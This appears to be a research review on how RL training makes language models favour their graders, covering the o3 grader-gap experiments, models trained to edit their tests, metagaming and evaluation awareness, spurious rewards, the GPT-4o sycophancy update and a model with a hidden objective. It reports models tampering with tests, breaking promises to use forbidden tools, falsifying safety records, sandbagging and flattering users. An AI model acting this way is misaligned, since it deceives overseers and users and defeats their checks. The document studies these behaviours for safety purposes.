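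The method did less well on three longer or more complicated evaluations, where the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users on average. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. It still favored the grader less than the original did. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two checkpoints than at establishing whom a single checkpoint favors, because if one authority's documents happen to be more persuasive, they affect both checkpoints.

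The second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RL on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had played no part in that training. Averaged over the three opposing authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), the grader gap for comprehensions changed as follows:

| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
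|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something broader than one trick. But the comparison is with the original models, not with copies given the same amount of RL with secure tests, so some of the increase could have come from additional coding RL in general.

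Each of these figures also depends on a single fine-tuning run per copy. Across five runs of one setting on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the final rates of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so completely new documents might produce more variation. Still, chance variation of this size couldn't explain a rise from 33 points to 86.

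### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused part of o3's RL. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The style choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops at them.

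On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. How often it sided with one of those three over another changed comparatively little. If the model had only become less inclined to follow OpenAI's leadership, it should also have sided with the leadership less often against users and EU law. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises. It was smaller on ordinary agentic coding and tasks with ethical dilemmas, where the evidence was mixed.

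A later checkpoint might also remember the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps don't rule this out, because better memory of two authorities' preferences wouldn't change a gap if the model ignores both. The researchers separately examined this explanation, longer reasoning, and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

The most striking results concern honesty. In the test about promises, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The models broke the promise at these rates:

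| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The enrichment ratio between the early and late checkpoints depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. Promise-breaking became about 2.2 times as common when the model believed the grader rewarded completion, and fell to about 0.4 times its earlier rate when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A single before-and-after count would have missed one of these changes. In Højmark and colleagues' second honesty test, where the model faces a penalty unless it falsifies safety records, the difference in behavior between the two beliefs was again small early in RL and large later.

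Before this document training, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so teaching it that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Teaching it the opposite nearly eliminated the behavior. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and draw attention to it. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other instead of with the original checkpoint.

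In one example the researchers picked, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated breaking a commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and used the forbidden tool anyway. The experiment is good evidence that this model's honesty came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It covers one RL run in one family of models, and the released o3 had further training.

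### Reasoning about graders and oversight

OpenAI's data on o3's reasoning show a similar trend over the same stretch of RL. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose tenfold, from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

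Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the test with falsified records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The incentives in the task mattered more. In another test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Remarks about being evaluated became more common during RL in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

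Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period, so the increases in metagaming and the grader gap don't seem to have been by-products of widespread cheating. A developer who monitored only the rate of successful hacks would have seen little cause for concern.

Metagaming was less common in the deployed o3 than at the end of this RL in two tests, and more common in a third. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. In the test with an incentive to underperform, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test with falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In that last test, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words. OpenAI was still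 working on ways to tell these explanations apart.

Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of the grader in its models' internal activity. According to the system cards that Højmark and colleagues review, a monitor found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and the difference grew during training.

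These findings concern awareness, and a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it. To test whether this awareness affected behavior, Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This lowered the model's reward in training environments, so the representation did influence its behavior. Most of the changes were in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic did not see a marked increase in misaligned behavior. The o3 experiment also began with style, but it showed a large effect on honesty as well.

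### No such effect in Olmo 3

The one published attempt to repeat the experiment on an open model found no such effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji published the code, documents, trained adapters (small sets of added weights) and all evaluation outputs, so others can check the result.

The method may have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the training didn't instill the beliefs well enough to affect its behavior. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader, then checking whether the method detects this, would help distinguish these explanations.

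If the result is correct, Olmo's size is one possible explanation. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and a smaller model may have a less precise concept of a grader. But large size alone isn't enough to produce a large gap, because the original Kimi K2.5 is far larger than gpt-oss-120b and had a gap of only 2 points. That comparison is imperfect, since the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to Kimi.

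Olmo may also have had too little RL. Olmo 3.1 32B has the same base model and training data as Olmo 3 32B but about three more weeks of RLVR. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that this roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. They also found that such remarks were almost absent in pretraining, rose during SFT, fell sharply during DPO and rose again during RLVR. Olmo's RL was therefore long enough to change how the model talks about tests. Measuring the grader gap in Olmo 3.1 would directly test whether more RL also makes it more reward-seeking.

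The training environments are probably the best explanation of the three. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by a member of the Olmo team, describes coding RL in which the reward comes from running test cases on the model's program. Thinking about the grader offers little advantage over solving the problem there. By contrast, some o3 checkpoints often worked in environments where they could search for the grading script and read it, and Redwood's models could edit their tests. The jump in gpt-oss-120b's grader gap also supports this explanation, since the model's size stayed the same while RL taught it to exploit its tests. But the jump could also come from the additional RL, because the original model had neither the editable tests nor the extra training.

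## What a rise in a behavior says about the reward

When a bad behavior becomes more common during RL, a flawed reward is the obvious explanation. But inferring a flaw from the rise requires four premises:

1. The behavior really became more common.
2. RL caused the rise.
3. The reward favored the behavior, so the rise did not come from the training algorithm or from chance.
4. The designers did not want the reward to favor it.

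Careful counts can establish the first premise, and a comparison with the checkpoint where RL began can establish the second. The last two need other evidence.

### Reading the reward from changes in probability

The argument for the third premise uses the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes one response 20 times as likely and another response to the same prompt twice as likely. We can calculate, without seeing the grader, that their rewards must differ by 0.1 × (log 20 − log 2), or about 0.23. DPO relies on the same identity. It treats β times the log ratio as a response's reward and trains the model so that the better response in each pair has the higher reward, so it needs no separate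 reward model.

The calculation is only approximate for a whole category of responses. On the earlier hard prompt with β = 0.2, tampering became 37.7 times as common and everything else 0.63 times as common. The calculation gives a reward gap of 0.82, but the average rewards differ by 0.99. The estimate is too low because the exponential gives extra weight to the few honest solutions that pass.

This method works only for comparing responses to the same prompt. Tampering earned the same reward on the hard prompt and the easy one, but its enrichment differed greatly between them. The method also requires a training run that used a KL penalty and reached the optimum, and carry-over from other prompts can distort the result.

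A similar identity holds for a single update, even if training hasn't reached an optimum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove it for an idealized version of GRPO in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. After a small step, the log of the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is approximately the step size times the token's advantage, measured relative to the average for that position. But the advantage depends on the scores in that particular batch, so if a coin toss decided each score, the ratios would reflect the coin tosses. These random effects may not cancel out over a long run. In a 2025 experiment, behavior changed a lot under random rewards.

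### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1.

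The random reward also made the model write Python more often. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this "code reasoning". Under the random reward, its rate rose to 95.6%, an enrichment ratio of 1.47. The highest possible ratio from that starting rate is 1.54. Someone who relied on this rise to infer what was rewarded would wrongly conclude that the reward favored Python.

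Code reasoning probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. Before RL, the model got 60.9% of its answers right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. But rewarding only wrong answers that contained no Python still raised accuracy on MATH-500 about as much as before, so other habits must have contributed too.

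Random rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. The Llama models wrote no code, so RL had no coding to amplify. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but those answers were right 21.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for its answers without code.

### Why noise might favor a behavior

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, a random reward should make answers with Python less likely as often as it makes them more likely. To explain the rise, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far training on one batch can change each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 60% to 72%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. They argue that this asymmetry favors habits that are already common. When they turned clipping off, code reasoning no longer rose reliably, although results varied widely between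 seeds. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the revised abstract from February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping.

Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. But under random rewards the rest of the update averages out, while a small but consistent effect from clipping can accumulate, so this comparison is not decisive. Their training runs are better evidence, because accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and in QwQ-32B.

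They suggest instead that strong models benefit because random scores do less damage when most responses are correct. In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, accurate scoring would give the correct ones a total reward of 4 above the group average. With 14 correct, the total would be 1.75, so random scoring loses less signal. This helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve, because random scoring on average removes all of this signal and adds no other.

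Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the effect to leaked test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and argues that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to memorized shortcuts.

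The measured gain also depends on the starting score. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of irrelevant text raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain attributed to RL should at least exceed the gain from better prompting alone. Part of the 21.4 points may therefore reflect a poor prompt in the "before" measurement. The 65.0% rate of code reasoning came from the same default prompt, so researchers should measure that rate under other prompts too.

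In the most recent challenge, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

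Leaked test questions can't be the whole explanation, because the problems were synthetic. Response quality can't be either, because both checkpoints learned from the same responses. But chance had a large influence. In the set of runs with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The improvement was broader in the set with an average gain of 13.7 points, where the runs other than the best one still gained about 12 points each on average.

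In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction evidently brought out a way of working that training could reinforce, even with no problem to solve.

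These results leave the mechanism unsettled, but they show that a behavior can become much more common when the reward doesn't favor it. A fifteenfold rise in a rare behavior such as test tampering might still be evidence that the reward favors it. Code reasoning was already common, and if clipping favors common habits, it should make tampering rarer, so it can't explain the rise. This argument is reasonable when several runs show the same rise, but it is much weaker for a single run, since chance alone took one OLMo run from 13.5% to 80.0%.

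### When the reward is correct

The fourth premise can fail even if the reward did cause the rise. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, every score was correct, so a developer checking the grader for mistakes would find none. The sycophancy came from training prompts in which copying suggestions earned reward.

It is useful to call a reward flawed when it ranks responses to the same prompt differently from how its designers would. A test suite that passes a rigged solution is flawed in this sense, because it ranks that solution above an honest one that fails. The arithmetic grader is not flawed in this sense, because it ranks responses as its designers would. Calling every reward that produces sycophancy flawed is less useful, because it makes the inference from sycophancy to a flawed reward true by definition and doesn't help a developer decide what to change.

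Some rises are desirable, at least in some contexts. A developer may want RL to make a coding agent run more tests. A playful style may suit users who ask for it but annoy others. For a behavior like this, whether a rise counts as a flaw depends on the prompts in the measurement, so the designers need to state what they want before they see the results.

### When a flawed reward produces no rise

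A reward can be flawed even if no unwanted behavior becomes more common during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward can evaluate only what the model tries. If a test suite would pass a hack but the model never tries it, the finished model will show no sign of the flaw. A longer run, or a starting model that had examples of the hack in its training data, could expose it.

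One reward can also hide a flaw in another. Suppose a system combines a main score that is 0.3 higher for a correction than for flattery with a user-rating score that is 0.5 higher for flattery. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward is 0.14 higher for the correction. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.02 higher for flattery. The user-rating score is flawed in both cases, but counts of flattery before and after training would probably reveal the flaw only in the second.

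### Four tests of cause

The easiest test is to label each response in the training log for the behavior, then check whether responses that show it scored higher than other responses to the same prompt. Pooling different prompts can reverse the result, as it can when comparing rates of the behavior. If flattery is more common on hard prompts, where all answers score lower, flattery may seem to lower the reward in the pooled data even though it raises the reward on every prompt.

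Even among responses to the same prompt, a behavior may correlate with reward because of some other feature. Flattering answers, for example, might also be longer or more detailed. Researchers can rule this out with matched pairs, editing a response so that only the behavior changes and scoring both versions. For tampering, they can submit the same broken program with and without the edit to its tests. If the edit raises the score from 0 to 1, the grader rewards tampering directly.

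Matched pairs miss behaviors that earn reward indirectly. Adding Python to a finished solution doesn't change its final answer, so both versions get the same score when graded against an answer key. But a model that starts by writing Python may reach the right answer more often. To detect such an indirect effect, researchers have to make the model use the behavior from the start and see whether its average reward rises, as Shao and colleagues did with accuracy.

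A control run changes the reward and keeps everything else the same. A run with a random reward shows how much the behavior rises when the reward favors no behavior, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a routine check. A random reward produces an update on almost every prompt, while a real grader often doesn't, because it gives every response to the prompt the same score. Shuffling the real scores among the responses to each prompt would therefore be a closer match. A corrected reward makes a better control when one is available, as in the o3-mini comparison of a weak grader with a strict one, but either kind of control needs several seeds.

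The results to expect depend on why the behavior rose:

| Cause of the rise | Reward on the same prompt | Matched pairs | Control with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards the behavior directly | Higher with the behavior | Scores differ | No consistent rise |
| The behavior helps the model earn reward | Higher with the behavior | Scores are equal | No consistent rise |
| The algorithm favors common habits | No consistent difference | Scores are equal | Similar rise |
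| Learning carries over from other prompts | No consistent difference | Scores are equal | No consistent rise |

The final test is to remove the suspected cause, retrain, and see whether the rise disappears. The new run has to start from a checkpoint that predates the behavior, and the developers should change nothing else. This test gives the most direct evidence about the original run, but it is also the most expensive for a large model.

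### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for the GPT-4o update it released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

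The fourth premise clearly holds here, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. The first probably holds too, although the company gave no before-and-after rates and had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

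The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Withdrawing the update removed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one mattered. OpenAI could have tested the ratings reward by training the same update without it, or by using it to score matched pairs of agreeing and correcting answers. To check whether the changes interacted, it would have needed to train with different combinations of them, which for three changes means eight runs, including one with none.

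### Goblins and other overused words

The evidence is better for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI ran the first of the four tests, comparing outputs on the same tasks, and linked the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality. The comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and nearly a quarter of the datasets showed no positive effect.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the creature words from that of the playful style around them. The Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language", so an answer with a goblin in it was probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score. If the reward favored playfulness in general, other habits could still develop after goblins were filtered out, and OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had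 become tics as well.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Anyone who inferred the reward from the ratio on ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that it favored these mentions there too. The behavior learned with the prompt carried over to responses without it, and reuse of the model's outputs in later fine-tuning may have reinforced this effect.

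OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so we can't tell from a later fall in goblin mentions how much each change contributed. Some of the fall in ordinary use came from OpenAI retiring the Nerdy personality, which reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking by changing the prompts but not the model.

The jump in "delve" that Kobak and colleagues found in biomedical abstracts is good evidence that chatbots had influenced the writing, but it doesn't show whether the models picked up the word in pretraining, fine-tuning or RL. To find out, researchers would have to count the word in one model's outputs on the same prompts after each stage. If its use rose during RL, they could replace "delves into" with "examines" in otherwise identical answers and check whether the reward model scores the originals higher.

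### A behavior that the reward never favored

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model in which a flawed reward led to behaviors that were never rewarded. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described all 52 as real.

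Next, they used supervised fine-tuning and RL to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The fine-tuning data excluded conversations where any of the other five could have come up, and the RL reward did not depend on whether the model exploited them. For each error, they measured how often the model exploited it when it had the opportunity. After training on the documents, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The fine-tuning and RL substantially increased its exploitation of both the 47 errors and the other five.

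One of the five was the claim that reward models give higher scores to poems that end by discussing themselves. The trained model began to write such endings. A developer who compared scores for responses to the same prompt, or for matched pairs, would find that the RL reward did not favor them. The reward did contain 47 other errors, and by exploiting those the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

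Two further experiments support this interpretation. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents, the model exploited the errors much less. When they gave the trained model news articles about newly discovered errors, it sometimes exploited those too. It did this less often when the articles attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it had not simply become more suggestible. Supervised fine-tuning was unnecessary, but it made the model more likely to try the behaviors during RL.

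The researchers also asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the documents and worked out the cause. The fourth could only send the model prompts. It knew about the poem endings but never found the correct explanation, and it identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviors. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that the developers had simply trained the model to write poems that way.
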